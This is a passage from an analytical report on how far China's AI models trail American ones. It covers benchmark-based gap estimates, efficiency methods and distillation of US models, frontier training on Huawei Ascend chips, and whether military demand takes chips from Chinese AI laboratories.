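It then finds the scores that best fit the results. Using these scores, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, an OpenAI model released eight months earlier. On CAISI's rescaled scores, V4 got 800 and the newer GPT-5.5 got 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 solves half the time.

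DeepSeek's own technical report puts V4 three to six months behind. Much of the disagreement with CAISI comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 scored about as well as American models released two months before it. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included private ones, whose answers a developer could not have trained on. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in showing that American models lead, but CAISI's method is harder to bias than a company's own selection.

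Security tests give a similar range. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used 70 tests of narrow hacking skills to compare V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with closed models, whose parameters are not public. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), V4 and GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, and the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

| Assessment | Models compared | Gap in months |
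|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and American models | 8 |
| DeepSeek's own estimate | DeepSeek V4 and the best models | 3 to 6 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, on hacking skills | 4 to 7 |

Other accounts suggest that the AI gap between China and the US has almost vanished. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at 3%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that the gap had "closed almost completely".

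Two models can score within a few percentage points of each other and still be many months apart, because the best models score close to 100% on the easier tests. In CAISI's results, V4 and GPT-5.5 were within three points of each other on all three mathematics tests. But on a private test of translating software into another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. An average over mostly easy tests would hide most of that difference.

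The reaction to Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows the same problem. In a ranking based on people's votes, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead had collapsed. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in an average of 20. These results cover only hacking, so K3 may be closer to the best models in other fields.

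All the measured gaps in months date from July 2026 or earlier. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, only slightly more than CAISI had measured in the spring.

### What efficient methods save

A lag of seven or eight months seems short given a tenfold gap in computing power. If the largest training runs grew fourfold every year, a laboratory with a tenth of the computing power would be about 20 months behind. Either the makers of the best Chinese models have more chips than the start-ups' accounts suggest, or they get more out of each chip.

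Sparse models, such as DeepSeek-V3, save arithmetic by using only some of their parameters for each token. V3 needs one-eighteenth of the arithmetic per token that a model of the same size would need if it used all its parameters. The real advantage is smaller, because a model that used them all would probably perform better. The chips still have to store every parameter and send each token's data to the parameters it needs, so sparse models do little to relieve a shortage of memory or slow links between chips. American companies can use sparse models just as easily, and Google researchers published a sparse language model in 2017.

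Low-precision arithmetic might cut the number of H100s needed for the run in the example from 186,000 to 93,000, if every step used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. In practice the reduction is smaller, because some steps still need higher precision. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alibaba can use lower-precision numbers to halve the memory its Qwen models need without making them worse, and that Moonshot trained a model to run on 4-bit numbers.

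This method most benefits laboratories with the newest chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips get a further speed-up from 4-bit arithmetic, but the older H100 and H200 do not. Huawei's Ascend 950 also supports 4-bit arithmetic, so Chinese laboratories will benefit more from the method as supplies of that chip grow.

Reducing the computation needed for attention helps with long texts. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to the earlier ones, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1 million tokens requires about 500 billion comparisons. If the model compared each token with only 2,000 selected earlier ones, it would need 2 billion, or 250 times fewer. According to McGuire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), DeepSeek V4 combines attention methods to handle 1-million-token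 texts with a fraction of the computation V3 would need. The saving is small for short texts, because attention accounts for little of the computation there.

Z.ai claims a larger saving from a new design. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If independent tests confirm this, Z.ai may have found a partial substitute for the delayed GLM-5.5.

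These methods make Chinese models cheap to use. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. But prices are an imperfect measure of efficiency, because a company can sell at a loss or receive subsidies.

### Can efficiency make up for fewer chips?

A method that halves the computing power everyone needs for training does not narrow a tenfold gap in computing power. To catch up, Chinese laboratories need savings that their rivals cannot use. Epoch AI doubts that they have many. DeepSeek and others publish their methods, so American companies can copy them. Developing new methods also takes experiments, which are easier to run with more chips, and some methods save more in large training runs than in small ones. Chinese laboratories can copy American ideas too, but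 even one that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own.

However, scarcity also gives researchers a strong reason to try risky ideas that save computing power, while a company about to spend a billion dollars on one run may prefer a proven design. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that China's habit of releasing models openly also helps, because developers everywhere build on them and the improvements spread. The best example of a follower catching up with less computing power is DeepSeek-R1, which appeared months after OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and o1 about ten times as many, though it calls the figure for o1 speculative.

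Reasoning was an unusually large advance, and OpenAI had already shown that it worked. Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, but does not rule it out.

### Training on other models' outputs

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is the one method that clearly helps followers more than leaders. DeepSeek used about 800,000 of R1's answers, or 4 billion tokens, to retrain smaller models that Alibaba had already built. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that data once takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations, by the formula for training computation. Eight H100s could do that in about three days.

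| Model | Active parameters (billion) | Score on AIME, a school mathematics contest | Score on GPQA, graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest copy kept most of R1's ability on these tests, but the smaller ones lost a lot. Someone also had to pay for training R1 and Alibaba's original models. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the computation needed for a broad range of abilities by a factor of a few, rather than ten. With a fourfold saving, a tenfold gap in computing power would have the effect of a 2.5-fold gap. A laboratory still needs its own reinforcement learning to match the best reasoning models, and American companies can keep their strongest models private.

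Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting answers from its Claude models on a large scale. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, the most of the three, according to Denain and Wu. CFR attributes more than 16 million to DeepSeek alone, but that is probably the total for all three companies, because it contradicts Denain and Wu's account. At 10,000 tokens each, 13 million exchanges would contain 130 billion tokens, over 30 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1.

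OpenAI and Google have made similar accusations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's poor hacking results support his accusation. The results are weak evidence because, although a distilled model may do badly on skills that its training answers did not cover, any less capable model may do badly on them too.

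In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek said that the web pages used to train V3's base model included answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that it had not intentionally added OpenAI's outputs in the final stage of that training. This denial does not address Anthropic's later accusation. Accidental copying is plausible because AI-written text is now common on the web. For the same reason, Denain and Wu give little weight to a finding that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude.

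Chinese documents give better evidence that distillation of American models is widespread. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other records, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs. It notes that distillation is not illegal and is common in other countries. However, American companies' terms of service generally forbid using outputs to build competing models, so distillation can still breach a contract.

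American companies now try to detect and block such customers, and the delay to GLM-5.5 suggests that this has some effect. After OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

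## Can frontier models be trained on Chinese chips?

Companies have trained large language models from scratch on Chinese chips, but none of those models is known to be at the frontier. The largest run with public details, by the Chinese delivery company Meituan, took about 10²⁵ operations, a fiftieth of the 5 × 10²⁶ in the earlier example. Enough Chinese chips could do the arithmetic for a larger run, but keeping tens of thousands of them working together for weeks is harder.

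Claims about "training" often mix up two stages. In pre-training, a model learns from scratch on trillions of tokens. Post-training then adjusts the resulting parameters through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and usually takes much less computation. In June, Shen (2026) reported in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that Chinese developers widely used domestic chips for inference, but that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on them.

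### What training asks of the hardware

The chips in a training run have to combine their results at every step, so the others wait for the slowest one. Small delays therefore slow training more as a cluster grows. In *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), the state-owned operator China Telecom describes training a model on Huawei's Ascend 910C. Its engineers stopped background programs from interrupting the ordinary processors that feed work to the accelerators. This raised training speed by 1–2% on 512 accelerators and by 5–10% on 8,192.

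Memory bandwidth matters in training too. When a chip multiplies large matrices, it uses each number many times after reading it from memory. In other steps, such as rescaling results between layers, it uses each number only once or twice, so it spends much of that time waiting for data. The 910C is strong at matrix multiplication but weaker at these other steps. China Telecom therefore built its model with 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10% faster.

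A large model also has to be divided among many chips. One method, pipelining, gives each group of chips a few layers and passes the data from group to group. The later groups have nothing to do at first, and the earlier ones finish before the rest. With p groups and m batches of data, the idle share of the time is

idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With four groups and eight batches, the waste is 3 ÷ 11, or 27%. China Telecom avoided this waste by splitting every layer's parameters across many chips and collecting them just before use. On 1,024 chips, the time for one training step fell from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds. The method moves far more data between chips, so it works only where the links are fast.

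Larger clusters also fail more often. Suppose each chip, with its cables and share of the server, stops a run once every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. A cluster of 10,000 chips would then stop every five hours, and one of 50,000 every hour. Each time, engineers or software must replace the faulty part and restart from the last saved copy of the model. If that took 15 minutes, the larger cluster would lose a quarter of its time.

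### Joining weaker chips into larger systems

Huawei compensates for its chips' weakness mainly by connecting more of them. A CloudMatrix links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, and any chip can send data to any other at full speed. At the 910C's peak speed, the system can do about 1.8 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an Nvidia rack with 72 B200s.

CloudMatrix needs more than twice as much electricity as the Nvidia rack for the same peak arithmetic. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, puts 42 CloudMatrix systems at about 23 megawatts, or roughly 550 kilowatts each, while the Nvidia rack draws about 130 kilowatts. In the earlier example of a 90-day run, the 342,000 Ascend 910Cs would draw about 490 megawatts, compared with 150 megawatts for the 82,000 B200s.

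The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, connects up to 8,192 chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei cannot connect them all to one another at full speed. The system has 64 chips per rack, 16 racks per pod and eight pods. Each chip can send 1 terabyte per second into the network, but data for a distant chip crosses shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not published measurements of how much data gets through.

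Sparse models may suit this design. They divide most of their parameters into "experts" and send each token to a few of them, so their chips exchange many small messages. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 gives a rule for when this traffic need not slow the chips down. Sending a token to an expert and back takes 3h bytes, where h is the length of the list of numbers that represents the token. The expert then performs 6hd operations, where d is its own width, 3,072 in the larger V4 model. The chip can do this arithmetic while other tokens are in transit, and the transfers cause no delay as long as

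chip speed ÷ link speed ≤ 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte

The Ascend 950DT performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At the full link speed of 1 terabyte per second, its ratio is 1,000, well within the limit. The chip would have to wait for data only if congestion cut the link to about a sixth of its full speed or less. Nvidia's chips can also have trouble outside their own rack, where each chip's link drops from 0.9 to 0.1 terabytes per second. However, the rule covers only traffic to and from experts, and training also has to combine corrections from the whole cluster.

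### CANN and CUDA

CUDA is the software that lets programmers use Nvidia's chips for general calculations. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, appeared in 2018, more than a decade after CUDA. Both include libraries of kernels, short programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. A researcher trying a new kind of attention mechanism needs a fast kernel for it. Someone has often already written one for Nvidia's chips or solved a similar problem, but a laboratory using Huawei's Ascend chips is more likely to have to write and debug its own.

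Epoch AI judges Huawei's CANN software to be years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Nvidia has improved its software partly because leading laboratories keep pushing it to its limits and finding faults. Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei, especially as export controls push more of their work onto its Ascend chips, but they have only begun to do so.

DeepSeek is also trying to depend less on either system. It wrote many of V4's kernels in TileLang, a language in which a programmer describes a calculation once and software translates it for different chips. ChinaTalk quotes a Chinese technology blogger who expects this to greatly reduce the cost of moving to domestic hardware. Each type of chip still needs good translation software and its own adjustments.

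### The training runs so far

The table lists the main cases in rough order. Most of the evidence comes from companies with an interest in showing that Chinese chips work.

| Model and developer | Total parameters | Chips | Utilisation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei | 718 billion | About 6,000 Ascends | 30% | Moderate: detailed measurements, but from the chips' seller |
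| R2, DeepSeek | Undisclosed | Undisclosed number of Ascends | Undisclosed | Moderate that a run failed; low on the cause |
| GLM-Image, Z.ai (Zhipu) | 16 billion (9 billion plus a 7-billion image decoder) | Undisclosed number of Ascends | Undisclosed | Moderate: the developer's own statement, with few details of the run |
| LongCat-2.0, Meituan | 1.6 trillion | More than 50,000, type undisclosed | Undisclosed | Moderate: a consistent account that outsiders cannot verify |
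| Xing 4, China Telecom | 285 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Undisclosed | Moderate to high: a detailed report and a public broadcast |

Huawei's team designed its Pangu model around the company's Ascend chip. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes simulating about 10,000 designs and choosing the one that should run fastest on Ascend. The team also reduced traffic between servers and changed which intermediate results the chips stored. Utilisation rose from 18.9%, in an earlier set-up with about 4,000 chips, to 30.0%. The team's separate figures for tokens per second support this increase, as they imply that each chip became about 1.6 times as fast.

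At the final speed of 1.46 million tokens per second, the cluster would take about 117 days to process the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to train V3. Huawei reports that the finished model performs about as well as DeepSeek-R1. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that much the same software changes helped raise utilisation by 35% in relative terms for a smaller model.

**DeepSeek R2.** At about the same time, DeepSeek tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. 36Kr, translated by ChinaTalk, separately reports a "relatively serious" training failure in mid-2025, when DeepSeek was adapting to new chips. This may be the same failure.

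An insider told 36Kr that DeepSeek's staff also disagreed about the direction of training, so the hardware may not have been the only cause. Huawei's success with Pangu is consistent with the R2 story, because Huawei knew its own chips and software well and could choose a model to suit them, while DeepSeek had built its methods around Nvidia.

The evidence that Z.ai trains models on Chinese chips comes mainly from GLM-Image, a fairly small model that generates pictures. Z.ai says it trained the model on Huawei's Ascend hardware, and Shen also associates it with domestic chips. This doesn't show which chips Z.ai used to pre-train its much larger language models, such as GLM-5, and there is little public information about that.

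Meituan has made the most ambitious claim. In June 2026 it said it had trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. The model uses about 48 billion parameters for each token and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training took about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as for DeepSeek-V3.

Meituan did not name the chip, but said it had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. Cunningham points out that this rules out the Ascend 910C and the 950 series, and suggests that the chip was the 64-gigabyte 910B or something similar. Cunningham estimates that the training run took about 33 days, assuming the same 30% utilisation as Pangu and allowing for interruptions. Meituan says it never had to go back to an earlier copy of the model after an error during the run.

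The numbers are consistent with each other, though Meituan has not published the utilisation, failure rate or length of the run. In independent tests, LongCat scores near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, and below the leading models. The run is good evidence that a Chinese company can operate a very large domestic cluster, but not that it can use one to produce a frontier model.

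The best-documented recent case is China Telecom's Xing 4, which has 285 billion parameters and uses 17 billion for each token. If it was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens, as the larger V4 model was, that would have taken 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about the same as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. At 25% utilisation, 8,192 Ascend 910Cs could do that in 25 days.

*TeleChat to Xing4* gives the time per training step for several versions of the software, but not the utilisation. Utilisation is hard to calculate from these times because the tests used texts of 262,144 tokens. The usual formula leaves out attention, which accounts for much of the arithmetic at that length.

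In late November, China Telecom broadcast the status of its training cluster for three days, showing more than 8,000 Ascend chips running. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the company released a preview of the next version, Xing4.1, in early December. China Telecom is now training models with a trillion parameters on Ascend chips. This is limited evidence of what Chinese manufacturing can do, because TSMC probably made most of the 910C's logic dies.

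Chi and Xu also report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has confirmed that it pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. They do not say how many chips it used or what utilisation it achieved. ByteDance described the work as a way to gain experience for larger runs later, which suggests that these were not its most demanding models.

### Which chips trained DeepSeek V4?

The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion for each token, and learned from 33 trillion tokens. Its pre-training therefore took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly the same as LongCat's. Accounts of the hardware differ:

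- Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of the training, as Cunningham recounts. Huawei's own statement did not specify the stage.
- US officials assert that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to CFR.
- ChinaTalk also concludes that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips, though elsewhere in the same article it says only "probably". It describes the company as stuck with Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell.
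- DeepSeek's technical report does not name the training chips. CFR finds this notable because the report on V3 did name them.

DeepSeek's silence could be because it used smuggled chips, which it would have a strong reason not to admit, or because it relies on Nvidia chips it obtained legally, which would be politically awkward. The officials have not published evidence that would let outsiders choose between these explanations.

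DeepSeek could also have used Nvidia chips for pre-training and Ascends afterwards, which would partly reconcile the accounts. Most of the time in reinforcement learning is spent generating answers, which resembles inference and suits Huawei's chips better than pre-training does. DeepSeek confirms in its technical report that it tested its method for moving tokens between experts on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. It reports that the method made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and some reinforcement-learning work up to 1.96 times as fast. These tests show that V4's software can run on Ascend, but not which chips DeepSeek used to pre-train the model.

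A transcript of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors leaked in July 2026. Liang reportedly said the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If they were all 910Cs running at 25% of their peak speed, they could pre-train V4 in about 37 days. A lack of computing power therefore does not rule out V4's pre-training on Huawei's Ascend chips, but Liang was describing the company's position in July, three months after V4's release. Liang also referred to the Ascend 950, which reached volume production only in early 2026, probably too late for V4's pre-training.

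Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips could handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training, but finds no proof that they were used for pre-training. DeepSeek most likely pre-trained V4 mainly on Nvidia chips. Which ones it used and how it obtained them remain disputed.

In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. This experiment was separate from DeepSeek's own work. The team adjusted all of the parameters, which would take about 26 terabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter. The chips have 128 terabytes in total, so the claim is plausible. But the team started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine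 DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported the same work and noted that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

The evidence for inference is much stronger. Chu (2026) reported in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that on 1 December DeepSeek released the code of DeepInfer, the system it uses to serve customers on Ascend chips. Other developers can now run and inspect the code.

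### What a frontier run would take

DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes this to a Chinese newspaper that cited several industry sources. A plan is weak evidence that Ascend can train frontier models, especially after the failure with R2, but V5 would be a far more important test than any model in the table.

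DeepSeek has also reportedly requested 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, ten times the number that Liang described. They would equal about 81,000 H100s on paper, fill about 20 SuperPoDs and cost about $5.9 billion at Huawei's September price. The order would take half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so DeepSeek could not get the chips quickly without leaving other customers short.

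DeepSeek could probably serve its present customers with 16,000 Ascends, so the size of the request suggests that it wants the chips for more than that. It could be preparing for large training runs, much higher demand or both.

DeepSeek could do the 5 × 10²⁶ operations of the earlier example in about 145 days with all 160,000 chips, if the whole run used 8-bit numbers at 25% utilisation. With 16-bit numbers, it would take about twice as long. No public run on Chinese chips has come close to that many operations or used even a third as many chips.

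A smaller run could still produce a strong model. Cunningham estimates that pre-training Moonshot's Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming it was trained on as many tokens as LongCat. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could repeat that in about 49 days, or between 33 and 146 depending on utilisation and failures. The same number of Nvidia's GB300s, a recent Blackwell system, could in theory do it in about five days.

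In Cunningham's model, one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three 950DTs for inference, but eight to ten for training. A laboratory with both kinds of chip therefore gains most by saving the Nvidia ones for training. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to use Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

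## Do military and specialised uses take chips from China's AI laboratories?

Military and specialised uses probably take very few chips from China's AI laboratories in peacetime. Most military electronics come from production lines that cannot make AI accelerators, and the military purchases on public record are tiny next to the orders of a company like ByteDance. Huawei's phones and the government's purchasing rules affect the laboratories more. But public records show only part of what the military buys, and in a war the state could take over civilian data centres.

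### Which uses share a bottleneck

A military order takes chips from a laboratory only if it uses up a scarce input that the laboratory also needs. The scarce inputs are SMIC's advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and Nvidia chips.

| Use | Advanced SMIC wafers | HBM | Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, missile or display chip at 28 nm or larger | No | No | No |
| Drone chip at 7 nm class, made in China | Yes, but few | No | No |
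| Server with Ascend 950PRs | Yes | No | No |
| Server with Ascend 950DTs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supercomputer like LineShine | Probably | Yes | No |
| Server with smuggled Nvidia chips | No | No | Yes |

Making a 28 nm radar chip takes essentially no chips from China's AI laboratories. SMIC could in principle move some lithography machines from a 28 nm line to a 7 nm one, but military orders are too small to affect that decision.

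A 7 nm drone chip competes with AI chips for wafers, though each one uses very little of a wafer. If the chip measures 100 square millimetres, about 640 fit on a wafer, and about 520 of them work at the illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre used earlier for the Ascends. Chips for a million drones would then take about 1,900 wafers. Those wafers could instead supply the logic dies for about 48,000 Ascend 950s, or 4.5% of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The actual loss of Ascends would be smaller as long as memory limits their production more than wafers do.

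A military data centre that uses Ascend 950DTs competes with the laboratories for wafers and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A military unit that only wants to run a finished model can choose the 950PR, which needs no HBM. No published source shows how the military divides its orders between the two chips.

### How large military demand is

The largest contract WireScreen found was for at most 3,792 accelerators, equal to 0.25% of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. This figure probably overstates the competition for Ascends, because the contract's price suggests it covered fewer accelerators, and they may not have been Huawei's.

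Nvidia draws a similar conclusion from the tenders. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, far more than the procurement documents show. Nvidia has an interest in playing down military demand, but it is right about the size of the published orders.

Published tenders give only a lower bound on military purchases, because they leave out classified ones. To take a tenth of Huawei's output, the military would have to buy 150,000 accelerators a year, enough for about 40 clusters the size of the largest on record. A programme of that size would be hard to hide completely, but the public evidence does not rule it out.

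Military budgets do not settle the question either. Huawei projects $12 billion of revenue from AI processors in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*. If the military bought only Huawei's Ascend processors, its yearly chip spending would equal 7% of that revenue by the lower of DigiChina's two estimates ($853 million) and at least a third by the higher (more than $4 billion). Most of the money must go on other chips, since weapons contain so many of them, but nobody outside the military knows how the spending is divided.

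Other specialised uses are also small. The memory in LineShine would be enough for about 10,000 Ascend 950DTs, or about 3% of the year's expected output of that model. By the earlier estimate, nine Ascend 950PRs could match 100,000 faces a second, so 100 cities, each with that workload, would need 900 of them.

### The larger rivals

Phones probably use more of SMIC's advanced capacity than accelerators do, based on the earlier wafer estimates. An older article, *Huawei rises as key AI chip supplier amid U.S. export bans*, reported that making more Ascend 910Bs, an earlier generation of accelerator, meant making fewer Kirin phone processors. Cutting Huawei's phone sales could therefore free far more wafers than ending the military's known purchases.

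Commercial customers are the other large competitors for these chips. TechNode reported that ByteDance planned to buy more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) of Ascend chips in 2026, after buying almost none the year before. That is nearly half of Huawei's projected AI revenue and about 100 times the value of the largest military contract. ByteDance wanted the chips partly because people were using its Doubao app and cloud services much more.

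DeepSeek requested 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a similar reason. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the company would use them for inference at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, and Huawei might need more than a year to deliver them all. Some of this year's 950DTs will also go to buyers outside China.

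| Order or cluster | Accelerators | Share of Huawei's estimated 2026 output | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest published military contract | 3,792 at most | 0.25% | Award documented; number of accelerators inferred |
| Ascend cluster in Shenzhen | 10,000 | 0.7% | Announced by the city |
| ByteDance's plan for 2026 | About 160,000 at the 950DT's September price, more at earlier prices | 11% or more | Press report; number inferred from the price |
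| DeepSeek's request | 160,000 | 11%, but spread over more than a year | Press report from unnamed sources |

ByteDance and DeepSeek both serve customers and develop leading models, so much of the competition for chips takes place inside each company. Chips used to answer customers' questions cannot train the next model at the same time, but that work earns revenue that can pay for more chips.

State-owned companies may become the AI laboratories' largest rivals for chips. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) describes plans by China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms operator, for gigawatt-scale data-centre parks. One gigawatt could run about 700,000 Ascend 910Cs at the power draw of Huawei's CloudMatrix systems, before allowing for cooling. China Mobile cannot get that many soon, but its plans show how much state demand could grow without any military orders.

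### Who decides where the chips go

People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese officials had begun intervening in how SMIC's scarce chips were distributed, trying to put Huawei first (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025, *America's semiconductor restrictions are biting in China*). The article does not mention priority for the military, though chips that SMIC makes for Huawei can end up in military servers.

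Smaller chip companies have to work around the shortage of wafers at SMIC. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* describes how MetaX, a Shanghai start-up, turned to older processes and linked several smaller chips. These systems use a lot of electricity, but they add computing power without using SMIC's scarcest wafers.

The government also shapes demand by listing products that public bodies should buy. In December 2025 it added Huawei's and Cambricon's AI processors to a purchasing list under Xinchuang, a long-running campaign to replace Western hardware and software in sensitive systems. TrendForce noted that officials had not published the updated list.

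A second list, published in May 2026, covers nine AI chips from seven companies. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba* (Li, 2026) names Huawei's Ascend 310 and 910, two chips from Alibaba and one each from five smaller designers. Two state bodies that assess information security and secrecy gave the chips three-year certifications. *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (MLex, 2026) reports that the criteria include the chips' core technologies and security safeguards.

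In practice, government agencies and large state-owned companies use the May list as a catalogue, according to Tom's Hardware. Cambricon's absence from it does not mean its products failed, because companies choose whether to submit chips. Listing makes a chip acceptable to state buyers but gives no buyer priority in getting it. The lists affect the laboratories indirectly, by steering state money towards Chinese chips that the laboratories also want.

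Guidance to data centres also adds to demand for Huawei's Ascend chips at a time when the company cannot fill its orders. The government reportedly told state-backed data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Bresnick describes a looser instruction to data-centre operators in general, to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers.

Laboratories can also appeal to officials. DeepSeek asked officials to encourage Huawei to speed up its delivery, according to Channel Insider. The request suggests that DeepSeek had no guaranteed place in the queue and thought officials could change the order of deliveries.

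### Do military orders come first?

No published Chinese law appears to give military chip orders automatic priority in peacetime. The US Defense Production Act lets the government make manufacturers fill its orders before others. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the law firm Haynes Boone wrote in *Is there a law in China similar to the US Defense* that China had no law that did this openly.

Article 54 of China's National Defence Law is consistent with that. In the English text published by China Daily, *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), the article requires companies that take military orders to deliver goods of the required quality. It gives military traffic priority at ports, stations and airports, but does not give military orders priority at factories.

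Once the state declares a defence mobilisation, companies that supply military production would have to meet its needs before those of other customers. This duty, in Article 47 of the April 2026 draft of the revised National Defence Mobilisation Law (published in Chinese as NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)*, 2026), covers equipment, materials, components, data and software. The article does not name chips, but a chipmaker would almost certainly count as such a supplier. Hoffman explains in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that the revision extended an existing duty to data and software.

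Informal priority for military orders is harder to judge. A state-owned chipmaker is unlikely to refuse an urgent military request, whatever the law requires. But the military's known purchases are so small that Huawei could fill them first with little effect on other customers.

### When domestic chips free Nvidia chips

Military purchases of Chinese accelerators may help the laboratories. A unit that runs its translation software on Ascend chips does not need to buy Nvidia chips for it, which leaves more for companies training models.

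The gain arises because Nvidia's advantage is larger in training than in inference. Suppose the military takes 3,000 Ascend 950DTs for inference instead of 1,000 Nvidia GB300s, which by Cunningham's estimate do about the same work. If a laboratory gets the Nvidia chips, it gains as much training capacity as 8,000 to 10,000 Ascends would provide. That is much more than it loses, even if the military's 3,000 Ascends would otherwise have gone to it.

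Chinese policy partly follows this logic. Bresnick cites reports that officials told laboratories to use Chinese chips for inference, while considering whether to let them have Nvidia's H200 for advanced research and development. DeepSeek plans to divide the work the same way, using Ascend chips for inference and Nvidia chips for training.

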